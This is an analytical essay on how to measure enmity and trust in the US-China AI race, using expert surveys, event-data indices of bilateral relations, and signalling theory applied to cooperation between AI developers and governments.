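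Distrusting one's own side also lowers e, because it makes a person value that side's success less. Suppose two Americans both value a Chinese success at 50 and a disaster at 0. One values an American success at 100 and has an e of 50/100, or 0.5. The other doesn't trust the Pentagon with powerful AI and values an American success at only 70, so their e is 20/70, or about 0.29.

Zhang and colleagues warned that the low score for US-China competition might come from the wording of their question. They had asked how important it was for companies and governments to "carefully manage" the issue, and some researchers may have thought the risk was real but doubted that management would help. Respondents whose first degree was from China rated the issue at 2.26, compared with 1.59 for those whose first degree was from Europe. Very few respondents worked in China, so the survey gives little idea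 of what people at Chinese developers think.

In spring 2020, researchers at CSET emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies, and 160 (4%) replied. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) report in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* that 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% felt neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The Google protest may therefore have made AI professionals seem more hostile to the military than they are.

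These professionals trusted their own employers and universities most to develop AI in the public interest. Like the distrustful racer, they may therefore want to win even if they feel no enmity toward their rivals. If the staff of every developer believe their own is the most careful, most of them must be wrong.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT and the founding of Anthropic. Newer surveys, one of 2,778 published researchers and one of 272 international experts, focus on AI's future and its risks. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites both, along with an open letter that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed in summer 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They apparently want to be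 able to slow down together with their rivals. But only people who agree with a letter sign it, and someone could sign because they fear a disaster, whatever they think of a rival's success.

### How threatened policymakers feel

Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, compared policymakers with the public. In December 2022 they asked 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public to rate, from 0 to 6, how much the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad, threatened American interests. The experts included 255 policymakers who had served under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump, as well as think tank researchers and academics.

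Policymakers' average rating was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than those of the other three groups, which were all closer to neutral. Policymakers may know more about the threat, or people who see threats may be more likely to choose the job. Training seems to matter too. Among think tank researchers, security specialists gave ratings about half a point higher than their colleagues did, while experts on East Asia tended to give lower ratings than other experts. The average from any survey of experts therefore depends on which kinds of expert answer it.

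Republican policymakers gave ratings 1.05 points higher than Democratic policymakers did, but the gap between the parties was only 0.28 points among the public. So a change of administration could change a government's enmity considerably, even if no individual's views changed.

Leaders may also be willing to accept more risk to oppose China than the public is. In 2020, opinion leaders supported an American defence of Taiwan and the public opposed it, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Divisions on US-China Policy*.

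Lin and Ralston also tested whether China could reassure Americans. Their respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the initiative in Africa overstated. Some also read one of three reasons:

| Wang's reason | Main effects on the threat rating |
|---|---|
| China is cancelling and restructuring African debts | Down 0.5 among think tank researchers |
| Everyone can gain, including the United States | Down about 0.5 among Republican, security and East Asia experts |
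| America invests in Africa too, so criticism is hypocritical | Up about 0.23 among policymakers and the public |

None of the messages seemed to reassure policymakers as a whole. Because Lin and Ralston tested several messages on many groups, chance may explain some of the effects. Their questions were about infrastructure, and an offer to let inspectors into a Chinese AI company might have a very different effect from a promise of debt relief.

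Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that foreign policy experts considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules on AI. This doesn't necessarily indicate trust, because the questionnaire for CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* asked who would most likely have driven a binding framework if one emerged by 2035. An expert who thought such a framework almost impossible could still choose the United States and China. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

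### How much risk practitioners would accept

The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues includes the item closest to the indifference question that defines e. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, invited 350 American national-security practitioners to take part, and 111 completed the survey between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked in the US government, some as under secretaries or generals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, funded the survey.

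In a survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe and gave the highest chance they would find acceptable. The report describes this threshold as the risk they would accept in pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate at or above their threshold, though the risk would be just acceptable to those whose two answers were equal.

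The published results also limit how high some respondents' enmity can be. The survey defined a catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents put the chance of one by 2050 at 5% or more. If the 61% were comparing that same estimate with their thresholds, at least 21% of respondents must have had both an estimate and a threshold below 5%, so they would not accept even a 5% risk of catastrophe to keep America in the lead. If losing the lead means a Chinese victory, their e is below 0.05.

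Even this may be too high, because respondents probably did not assume that a Chinese victory would be safe. For an official who would accept at most a 5% risk to stay ahead, e is 0.05 if they expect a Chinese victory to carry no risk, about 0.02 (1 − 0.95/0.97) if they expect it to carry a 3% risk, and 0 if they expect a 5% risk. But some respondents may have thought that losing the lead meant only drawing level with China. They would accept less risk to avoid that than to avoid defeat, so their thresholds would understate e.

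The practitioners worried about China, and 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the two countries. But they disagreed about whether to concentrate on winning the competition or on arms control.

Their caution contrasts with official policy. The Defense Department wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI does not reliably do what people intend. Almost half of the respondents with government experience had worked in that department. An institution's choices can therefore imply a much higher e than the average among its current and former staff.

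### What Chinese specialists write

Published work by Chinese specialists partly substitutes for surveys of them. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, from Lancaster University, analyses 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 and drawn from China's largest academic database. All had the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The writers were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

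The United States appeared in 90 of the articles and was mentioned more often than all other countries combined. Interest grew quickly from 2015, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping its military lead with new technology. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated a leading player of the board game Go, which added to the alarm. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time.

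The articles described the United States as a rival, but also as a benchmark and an example to copy. Most of their writers wanted China to catch up with America and said less about overtaking it. This shows a belief about the margin, Δ, more than it shows enmity, e. One sentence comes closer to showing enmity: "Being backward means being under the control of others." A writer who believes this thinks losing would be very bad, though the sentence does not compare losing with an AI disaster. A few writers were more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo argued that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese military.

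The articles do not represent the Chinese military's official position, and they may not represent the views of its specialists either. People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and those at military institutes may gain funding if America seems far ahead. Most of the articles predate ChatGPT. A count of mentions also doesn't distinguish admiration from fear. Applying the same title search to American military journals would at least show whether their writers are as preoccupied with China as the Chinese writers are with America.

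### Who answers, and how frankly

Because nobody knows how the people who didn't respond to these surveys would have answered, the last column below gives the range of possible results among everyone invited. The lowest figure assumes that no non-respondents would have agreed, and the highest assumes that all would have. The ranges are approximate because some respondents skipped questions. The third survey, of think tank staff, is from *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024).

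| Survey | Response rate | Result among respondents | Possible result among all invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 17% | 68% want more priority for AI safety | 12% to 94% |
| Aiken and colleagues | 4% | 38% are positive about Pentagon-funded work | 2% to 98% |
| Cerny and Truex | 6% | 22% report social pressure over China policy | 1% to 95% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 32% | 61% put the risk at or above their limit | 19% to 88% |

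The extremes are very unlikely, but the ranges show how much the results depend on volunteers resembling everyone else. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Almost all the practitioners in the 2026 survey agreed that the national-security community underestimates the pace of AI. They belong to that community themselves, so either they are unusual members of it or they misjudge their colleagues.

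Cerny and Truex found signs that people misjudge their colleagues' views of China. In 2023 they emailed 7,841 people at 102 American think tanks and research organisations, and 495 completed the survey. About 22% reported that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, usually more confrontational ones. In 55 interviews, many people described framing their ideas in terms of threats to be more persuasive. One interviewee called the result "hawkflation", because people seem more hawkish than they are, especially to those who don't know them well.

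To measure this caution, Cerny and Truex made a random half of their respondents give their names. In general, having to give their names did not make people more confrontational. Those who reported social pressure did express more hawkish views when they had to give their names, but this is weaker evidence because the question about pressure came at the end of the survey, so having to give a name may have affected who reported it.

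If hawkflation is common, asking officials what their colleagues think will produce too high an estimate of enmity. Hawkflation may also affect the race, since officials who privately favour restraint might stay quiet because they think they are alone.

### A survey that would measure enmity

A better survey would put the indifference question to staff at the leading developers and to officials who work on AI. For an employee of an American developer, it might read:

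"A rival company is about to build superintelligence, and you know for certain that its system will be safe. Your company can still finish first, but with a 10% chance of a disaster that kills most people. Should it try?"

If the employee said yes, the next question would raise the risk to 30%. If they said no, it would lower the risk to 3%. A few such questions would narrow each person's e to a small range. The employee would answer once about an American rival and once about a Chinese one, in random order. Officials would answer questions about another country winning and about which company at home should win.

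Researchers could then repeat the question without promising that the rival's AI is safe. Call the highest risk that a person accepts in this version q. At that point winning is worth 1 − q and losing is worth t(1 − e), so:

t = (1 − q)/(1 − e)

The two answers together separate enmity from trust in the rival's safety, as these invented results for one employee show:

| Rival | Highest risk accepted if the rival is certainly safe (e) | Highest risk accepted if the rival performs as expected (q) | Trust in its safety (t) |
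|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 10% | 19% | 0.90 |
| Chinese company | 20% | 40% | 0.75 |

A separate question would measure the other kind of trust by asking how likely the rival is to keep to a pause if the respondent's own side does. Respondents could also guess their colleagues' average answers. Comparing these guesses with the real averages would show how much hawkflation there is.

The survey would need a random sample from a complete list of staff, and strict anonymity. An official who admitted to accepting a 30% risk of mass death could lose their job, so many would understate the risk they would accept or refuse to take part. With 111 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error on a percentage would still be about nine points. A follow-up question could identify people who did not believe the rival's AI was certainly safe.

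Researchers could add questions about enmity and trust to existing surveys. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues' *2024 Opinion Leaders Survey* covered 471 American foreign policy leaders, including people from Congress and executive agencies, and ran alongside a poll of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* draws on a panel of experts who answer new questions every few months, so researchers could use the panel to track changes in enmity.

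Surveys would be harder to run in China than in the United States, because Chinese officials would have even more reason than American ones to avoid an unapproved answer. There is a precedent in a project described by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) to survey elites and the public in both countries, with questions on mutual trust. Researchers might start with Chinese engineers who work abroad.

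## Scoring events between the United States and China

Speeches and surveys record what people say about a rival, but governments also sanction companies, hold summits and send warships. Political scientists record who did what to whom and when, and call these records event data. They then score each act by how hostile or friendly it was. Several datasets describe relations between the United States and China in roughly this way. None is about AI, but researchers could use them to build one that is.

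### From a news report to a score

In 2024 the US Commerce Department added 42 Chinese companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. To turn a news report of this into data, a program extracts an actor (the United States), a target (China) and a date, and assigns the action a code, in this case 172, for administrative sanctions. The codes come from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a catalogue of 20 broad types of act and more than 140 specific ones. Each code has a standard score on the Goldstein scale, which runs from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (Fan, Wo and Xiang, 2026) gave the Entity List decision a score of −7.0.

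CAMEO also divides acts into conflict and cooperation, and into verbal and material. Verbal acts are statements, promises and meetings. Material acts go further, for example by blocking a sale, delivering aid or moving troops. These events show the four combinations:

| | Conflict | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Beijing criticises the United States, February 2023 (−2.0) | Defence chiefs agree to resume military communications, 2024 (+4.5) |
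| Material | The United States adds Chinese companies to the Entity List, 2024 (−7.0) | China joins the World Trade Organization with American support, 2001 (+8.0) |

### Every event or only the major ones

Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database*, at Peking University, contains 1,772,126 events between the two countries from January 1979 to April 2026. They come from GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world and codes it automatically. The database scores American acts toward China separately from Chinese acts toward the United States. GDELT's coverage is continuous only from 2013, according to the database's *Timeline* page, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable.

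Automatic coding also produces strange errors. The database's *Risk Analysis* page lists the 20 events mentioned most often in the news, and five of them are "consultations" between Wuhan and Chicago in late January 2020. The dates match the announcements of Chicago's first coronavirus cases, the first of which was a woman who had returned from Wuhan. The events have scores of +1.9 and +2.8, the standard values for making and hosting a visit, so the program apparently coded a patient's journey as a diplomatic visit. It also recorded the visit in both directions. Eighteen of the 20 events have friendly scores, including talks on 10 May 2019, the day the United States sharply raised its tariffs on Chinese goods.

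Fan, Wo and Xiang tried to avoid such noise by collecting only major events. They had the language model Gemini search the web for important political events between each pair of United Nations members in every year from 1950 to 2024. Gemini found 833,485 events and assigned the codes and scores itself, using the standard values as a guide. For the United States and China in 2024, it recorded just seven events, which averaged −2.4. The five it listed for 2001 averaged +1.1, because China's entry into the World Trade Organization and cooperation against terrorism outweighed a collision between military aircraft.

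Each year's average then updates a running score between −1 and +1. If two countries have the same number of events every year, the new average has a weight of 30% and the old score 70%. A year like 2024 would therefore move a score of 0 only to about −0.07. This smoothing prevents a single incident from dominating the score, but a sudden improvement or breakdown in relations takes several years to show fully.

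Language models can invent events, so *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan, 2026) checked an earlier, smaller version of the database. Two trained coders reconstructed the events for 200 combinations of country pair and year without seeing the model's answers. Their annual scores correlated at 0.80 with the model's, slightly higher than the 0.76 between the two coders, and only three of the model's 856 events were fabricated. The results are somewhat less reliable for great powers. When Fan, Wo and Xiang compared Gemini with other language models, the correlation was 0.88 for randomly chosen cases but 0.82 for five major relationships, including that between the United States and China.

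### Measuring the coverage instead

Rogers and colleagues built the US-China Tension index, which measures the share of articles in seven leading American newspapers that mention both countries, a disputed issue and a word suggesting tension. It does not code events. To choose the tension words, research assistants read about 4,000 articles and selected more than 900 that discussed rising tension. The researchers then searched the selected articles for characteristic terms.

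Its correlations with the presidential speeches, bills in Congress and United Nations votes mentioned earlier are between 0.62 and 0.72, and it has a similar correlation with how often American companies discuss the tension in calls with investors. These figures are less impressive than they look, because any two series that rise over the same years will be correlated. The United Nations votes are also a weaker comparison than they seem. Fan, Wo and Xiang found that a standard measure of voting there barely changed when relations worsened after 2018.

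A better test was to apply the same method to other countries. The equivalent index for Japan fell over the period and the one for Canada had no trend, so the rise for China does not just reflect more negative news coverage in general. But the index measures public concern about tension, as Bo Sun explained when presenting it for Rogers and colleagues in 2024. An article about a possible sanction can therefore raise it as much as one about a real sanction.

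CEPII, a French economics institute, published another index in March 2026. In *Trade under Tensions*, Chevalier, Crozet and colleagues (2026) used GDELT's reports but discarded the Goldstein scores. They point out that GDELT would code a delivery of humanitarian aid as friendly even during a bombing campaign. They also ignored who acted on whom, because GDELT often gets this wrong. Their main measure, Shade, is the share of press agency reports mentioning two countries that are negative in tone or describe violence.

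Shade has the opposite weakness, because negative news that mentions two countries together may not reflect hostility between them. The United States and Israel are close allies, but their Shade was predominantly negative in 2024 because reports mentioned them together in connection with war. Chevalier and colleagues warn that Shade does not measure how closely two countries are aligned.

### What the four sources show for recent years

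| Source | Period | Recent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Peking University database | 1979 to April 2026 | Half of the 20 most-reported events fall within nine days in early 2020 |
| Major events coded by Gemini | 1950 to 2024 | Clear decline after 2018; four of the seven events in 2024 were hostile |
| US-China Tension index | 1993 to September 2023 | Above average since 2015, with a peak in March 2020 |
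| CEPII index | March 2015 to July 2025 | Mostly negative coverage in 2024 |

The Gemini database, the newspaper index and the studies of official language all show worse relations after 2018 than before. The sources differ on early 2020. The newspaper index peaked when the US government was blaming China for the pandemic, while the Peking University database recorded some of the most prominent news from the same period as friendly visits. The CEPII index also rose sharply, but it rose for most pairs of countries, so much of the increase was unrelated to US-China rivalry.

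Most of these series end too early to show how relations changed during 2026. More recent figures exist for a related quantity, uncertainty about trade policy. Baker, Bloom and Davis's *Trade Policy Uncertainty Index* for mainland Chinese newspapers fell from 757 in November 2025 to 324 in February 2026. The drop could mean that relations improved, but uncertainty also falls when hostility becomes predictable.

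### How friendly statements hide hostile acts

The Peking University database summarises the relationship with a conflict risk index:

risk = (material conflict + 0.5 × verbal conflict) ÷ all events × 100

Suppose there are 100 events in a month, of which 10 are material conflict and 20 are verbal conflict. The risk is (10 + 20 ÷ 2) ÷ 100 × 100, or 20. If officials then make 100 friendly statements, the total rises to 200 events and the risk falls to 10, even though neither government has withdrawn any sanctions. A month with a summit can therefore look safer simply because press coverage of the summit adds friendly events to the total.

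The weights cause a different problem, because a ban on selling advanced chips and the arrest of one suspected spy would each count as one act of material conflict. An average of Goldstein scores does distinguish between such acts, but friendly statements also dilute it. If researchers publish the number of hostile acts beside the index, readers can see whether a fall in the index came from less hostility or more friendly statements.

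### Building a series for AI alone

The Gemini database has a category for technology and space, which might seem a natural starting point. But that category covers joint space missions, accusations of technology theft and cancelled research projects. Export controls, which are among the most important acts in the AI rivalry, are under economic coercion. A researcher would need to search several categories:

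| Area | Acts to include | Categories in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls, sales licences, limits on rare earths | Economic coercion; strategic sectors |
| Models | Bans on a rival's models, accusations of copying, talks on AI risks | Technology and space; high-level meetings |
| Research | Joint projects, cancelled agreements | Technology and space; culture and education |
| Talent | Student visas, travel bans | Culture and education; movement of people |

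Even then, the database would supply too few events. Its list for 2024 leaves out the two governments' first formal talks on AI, held in Geneva that May, and the new American chip controls of December. The tariffs it does include covered electric cars and medical products as well as semiconductors. A series for AI would have to start from a wider collection, such as GDELT's news reports and the official notices in which both governments publish their rules.

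The next step is to decide which acts concern AI. A search for "Entity List" would find the 42 Chinese companies added in 2024, but the Commerce Department listed them for supporting Russia's defence industry. Chinese military exercises around Taiwan are a harder case, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Beijing would probably hold these exercises even if nobody were building AI, so it would be reasonable to leave them out and check whether including them changes the result.

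A language model could apply these rules to each report, and human coders could check a sample. The researchers would then combine all reports of the same act into one record listing the government responsible, the date, the area and whether the act was verbal or material. They could plot American and Chinese acts as separate lines. They should keep companies' decisions in a separate file, because a chipmaker that wants to sell to China is not acting for the US government.

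### Testing the series

GDELT can count the same event more than once, because one article can generate several event records and many articles can describe the same event. In the example above, if the program records one of the sanctions ten extra times, the risk rises from 20 to 27. Researchers could estimate the error by counting how many event records each of 50 official decisions produced.

The number of events in the Gemini database rises from 52,214 for the 1950s to 197,777 for the 2010s, and Fan, Wo and Xiang attribute part of the increase to better records. Changes in coverage are likely to distort counts of AI events even more, because journalists now report minor disputes that they would have ignored before ChatGPT. Rogers and colleagues divide by the total number of articles, which corrects for the amount of news but not for changes in what journalists consider worth reporting.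 A second series built only from official notices would show how much of a trend came from changes in press coverage.

**Language and censorship.** The CEPII index relies on brief press agency reports, often in English, because GDELT processes them most accurately. For an AI series, researchers could compare the scores of English and Chinese reports of the same acts. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* argues that media tone is better evidence of a government's attitude where the government controls the press. If so, a method that treats the *People's Daily* and *The New York Times* equally will misjudge at least one side.

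Event data drawn from news reports cannot include cyberattacks that nobody has discovered or conversations that officials keep private. When such acts become public, the program that codes events may give them the date of the news report, which can be years too late. Event data will also make Beijing look less hostile than it is if it gives more of its orders privately than Washington does. Washington publishes its export rules, whereas Beijing's warning to AI leaders about travelling to the United States became known through the press.

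**Scores made for war and diplomacy.** Joshua Goldstein published his scale in 1992, before governments competed over AI chips. Fan, Wo and Xiang's database gives the Entity List decision of 2024 a score of −7.0 and a large American sale of weapons to Taiwan in 2001 only −5.0, though few diplomats would call the Entity List decision more hostile. The standard scores also depend on the type of act, not its size, so a rule that cuts off one small company could get about the same score as one that cuts off an industry. Goldstein based his scores on the judgments of a panel of specialists, and researchers could ask American and Chinese experts on AI policy to rate typical acts in the same way. If the two groups disagreed, the researchers could calculate the series separately with each group's scores.

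With so few events, the results will be fragile however the events are scored. For example, without the exercises around Taiwan, the 2024 average would have been −1.5 instead of −2.4. An AI series might contain only a few important acts in a year, so a list of them would often be more useful than their average.

### Why hostile conduct does not reveal enmity

Even a perfect record of what governments did would not show what they wanted. Suppose the distrustful and hostile racers described at the start are governments. The distrustful one fears only its rival's carelessness and the hostile one minds losing, but both gain 0.3 from winning. An export control that raises either government's chance of winning by ten percentage points is therefore worth 0.03 to it. Both will impose the control if its disadvantages to them amount to less than 0.03, and the event data will be identical.

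Restraint is just as hard to interpret. A government might feel strong enmity but avoid hostile acts because it depends on its rival's chips, fears retaliation or is so far ahead that it sees no need to act. A government with little enmity might restrict exports because it worries about their use in weapons or because a domestic industry has asked for protection.

Researchers could learn more about enmity from event data if they could observe how a government responds to new information. After a reassuring inspection of its rival's safety work, a government that had imposed export controls out of distrust would no longer have a reason to keep them, but a hostile government would keep them.

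## Why some acts of cooperation reveal more than others

Acts by governments and companies that look friendly, such as sharing research or promising to be careful, are as hard to interpret as hostile ones, because a competitor that plans to exploit its rival has good reason to seem cooperative first. Economists and political scientists call this the problem of signalling. Their central idea is that an act is good evidence of someone's intentions only if someone with different intentions would have been less likely to do it.

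### Signals that cost the dishonest more

The theory began with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which describes an employer who can't tell which job applicants are productive. The less productive applicants would be worth 1 to the employer and the more productive ones 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

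The less productive applicants won't get the education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, even though it makes nobody in the example more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

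In the race model, helping a rival likewise lowers a developer's expected payoff more when its enmity is higher. Suppose a developer could let its only rival study an unreleased model, which would raise the rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The developer's expected payoff would fall by a tenth of its gain from winning, s − t(1 − e). If both safety levels are 0.9, the loss is 0.009 for a developer with an enmity of 0.1 and 0.072 for one with an enmity of 0.8. If the good publicity is worth 0.02, only the first developer will let its rival study the model. If it is worth 0.1, both will, and an observer learns nothing about their enmity.

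A refusal is harder to interpret, because the distrustful racer described at the start would also refuse, even though it has no enmity. Opening its model would leave it 0.03 worse off.

Spence also noted that a signal may be informative for some jobs but not others. Similarly, a large safety team may be evidence that a developer is careful, but not evidence of how much it would mind a rival's success.

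### Trust and reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied signalling to states that want to cooperate but fear that others will take advantage of them. In a 2005 book quoted by Wheeler (2008), he defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's own cooperation. This corresponds to one half of trust in the race model, the belief that a rival will keep an agreement if others do. A rival is trustworthy in this sense if it prefers to cooperate when its partner does, even if it isn't kind.

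Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. There is good reason to expect this difference, because either kind of state loses if it cooperates and the other side doesn't, but an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit its partner.

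How much an act of cooperation reveals depends on the size of the risk, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. When little is at stake, an untrustworthy state will cooperate to win confidence and exploit its partner later, when more is at stake. When too much is at stake, even a trustworthy state won't take the risk. Kydd's model always has a range in between where only trustworthy states cooperate, although the stakes must be smaller when trust is low.

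### How far one act should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability that a rival is trustworthy, a the chance that a trustworthy rival would do a certain act, and b the chance that an untrustworthy one would. After seeing the act, an observer should believe that the rival is trustworthy with probability:

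pa/[pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose the observer starts at even odds that the rival is trustworthy, so p is 0.5. The rival pledges to develop AI responsibly, which trustworthy rivals would do 95% of the time and untrustworthy ones 90%. The new belief is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.45), or 0.51. Suppose instead that the rival lets foreign inspectors into its data centres, which trustworthy rivals would do 80% of the time and untrustworthy ones 20%. The new belief is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.80. The table adds two other starting points and shows the effect of a refusal.

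| Starting belief | Rival makes the pledge | Rival refuses to pledge | Rival admits inspectors | Rival refuses inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

An observer who starts at even odds that a rival is trustworthy learns almost nothing when the rival makes the pledge but a good deal when it refuses, because untrustworthy rivals refuse twice as often as trustworthy ones. It would take 26 such pledges to raise the observer's belief that the rival is trustworthy to 0.80, assuming each pledge is independent evidence. But an untrustworthy rival that found one pledge worth making would probably make the rest, so later pledges would add even less.

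These percentages are invented, and nobody has a record of past AI races to calculate real ones from. So two observers who see the same act can reasonably reach different beliefs.

To measure the percentages, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play a two-round game in pairs for money. The researchers made some players trustworthy by paying them $1 in the second round if both players cooperated and $0.67 if they exploited a cooperative partner. They reversed these amounts for untrustworthy players. Players knew only the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round payoffs ranged from a fifth of the second-round payoffs to double them.

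Yoder and Haynes found that trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Cooperation was therefore better evidence of trustworthiness when it was riskier, as the theory predicts. But trustworthy players cooperated less often when the stakes were high, so two trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes.

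The players were much more suspicious than the theory predicts. Even when the initial chance of meeting a trustworthy partner was two in three, at most 54% of trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round. When trustworthy players should have cooperated in the first round, 43% did not. If governments are as cautious as these students, a refusal is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it seems. For example, if trustworthy rivals admitted inspectors only 57% of the time instead of 80%, a refusal would lower a 50% belief that a rival is trustworthy to 35% instead of 20%.

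### Tying hands, sinking costs and AI

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make a signal credible, "tying hands" and "sinking costs". A president who publicly promises to pause AI training has tied their hands if voters would punish them for breaking the promise. A government that spends a billion dollars on a joint safety laboratory has sunk a cost, because it cannot get the money back whatever it does next.

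*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds installment costs and reducible costs to two other types of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs come due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a laboratory. Reducible costs are paid now, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three types did so only when the cost was high.

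*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to AI. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it can't, an adversary might attack before the United States gains a decisive advantage.

Sunk costs are arguably a poor signal of restraint, because an aggressive state has more to gain from seeming restrained. Suppose that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a restrained state and 30 to an aggressive one, which would also keep its chance to dominate others. If a gesture would prevent the attack, both states will make it when it costs less than 10, but only the aggressive state will when it costs between 10 and 30.

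Tying hands has problems too. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This plan could fail if powerful AI made the United States so rich that losing the chips would hardly matter, or so strong that it could take them back.

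Any signal sent today also has to predict how the sender will behave once it is much stronger. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak. Leaders can also be replaced or change their minds. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a government is trustworthy now, but thinks a trustworthy government has a 40% chance of becoming untrustworthy once it is far ahead. If untrustworthy governments never improve, the chance that this one will be trustworthy then is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

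### A four-part test

Four questions help in judging how likely a hostile actor would be to do the same thing:

1. **Does the act expose something the rival could use?** This usually costs a hostile actor more, because it would mind the rival's success more.
2. **Would it be expensive to reverse?** If not, a hostile actor can cooperate until a better moment to stop.
3. **Can others check it?** If not, a hostile actor can pretend. Some claims are very hard to check. To be sure that a country has no dangerous AI, for example, inspectors would have to examine the systems they know about and rule out secret ones.
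4. **Would a hostile actor gain from it anyway?** The act might improve its reputation, help it avoid stricter regulation or weaken a common enemy.

Here is how the test applies to some hypothetical acts:

| Act | Exposes something useful? | Expensive to reverse? | Can others check it? | Would a hostile actor gain anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies sign a statement about safety | No | No | Only that they signed | Yes, in reputation |
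| Two companies write voluntary safety standards | A little | No | Partly | Yes, if this prevents a stricter law |
| Two companies share data on hackers who attack both | Some | Yes, for data already shared | Yes | Yes, against the hackers |
| A company lets a rival's staff test an unreleased model | Yes | Yes, because the staff will remember what they learn | Yes | A little, in reputation |
| A government keeps many of its chips in a neutral country | Yes, because the host could seize them | Yes | Yes | A little, if it only needs to gain time |

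The answers should not simply be added up, because a large enough benefit to a hostile actor can outweigh the other three answers. In the inspector example, suppose admitting them would also win the rival a valuable trade deal, so that untrustworthy rivals would do it 60% of the time instead of 20%. If trustworthy rivals admitted inspectors as often as before, seeing a rival do so would raise an observer's belief that it is trustworthy from 0.5 to only 0.57.

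The acts that reveal the most can also be dangerous. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which applied the idea of costly signals to AI in 2023, warned that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. A company that opened its model to one rival might lose its secrets to a third party. Friendly companies therefore have a reason to avoid the acts that would best prove their friendliness.

### Cheap acts that matter and costly acts that mislead

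An act that requires little sacrifice can make cooperation easier even if it is poor evidence of intentions. If two governments set up a hotline for AI accidents, trust between them should hardly change, because a hostile government would agree to this almost as readily as a friendly one. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors may keep racing because each would take too long to notice that the other had stopped. Officials could shorten that delay by using the hotline to report and confirm a pause, even if enmity and trust stayed the same.

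Small agreements can also lead to larger ones. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends a series of steps in which each side tests the other's good faith while risking little. The stakes have to rise, or a hostile rival could pass every test while waiting for a better chance to cheat.

*Multidimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2011) cites a result by the economists Crawford and Sobel that costless messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. A private assurance might therefore be informative between two companies that want much the same thing, but nearly worthless between bitter rivals.

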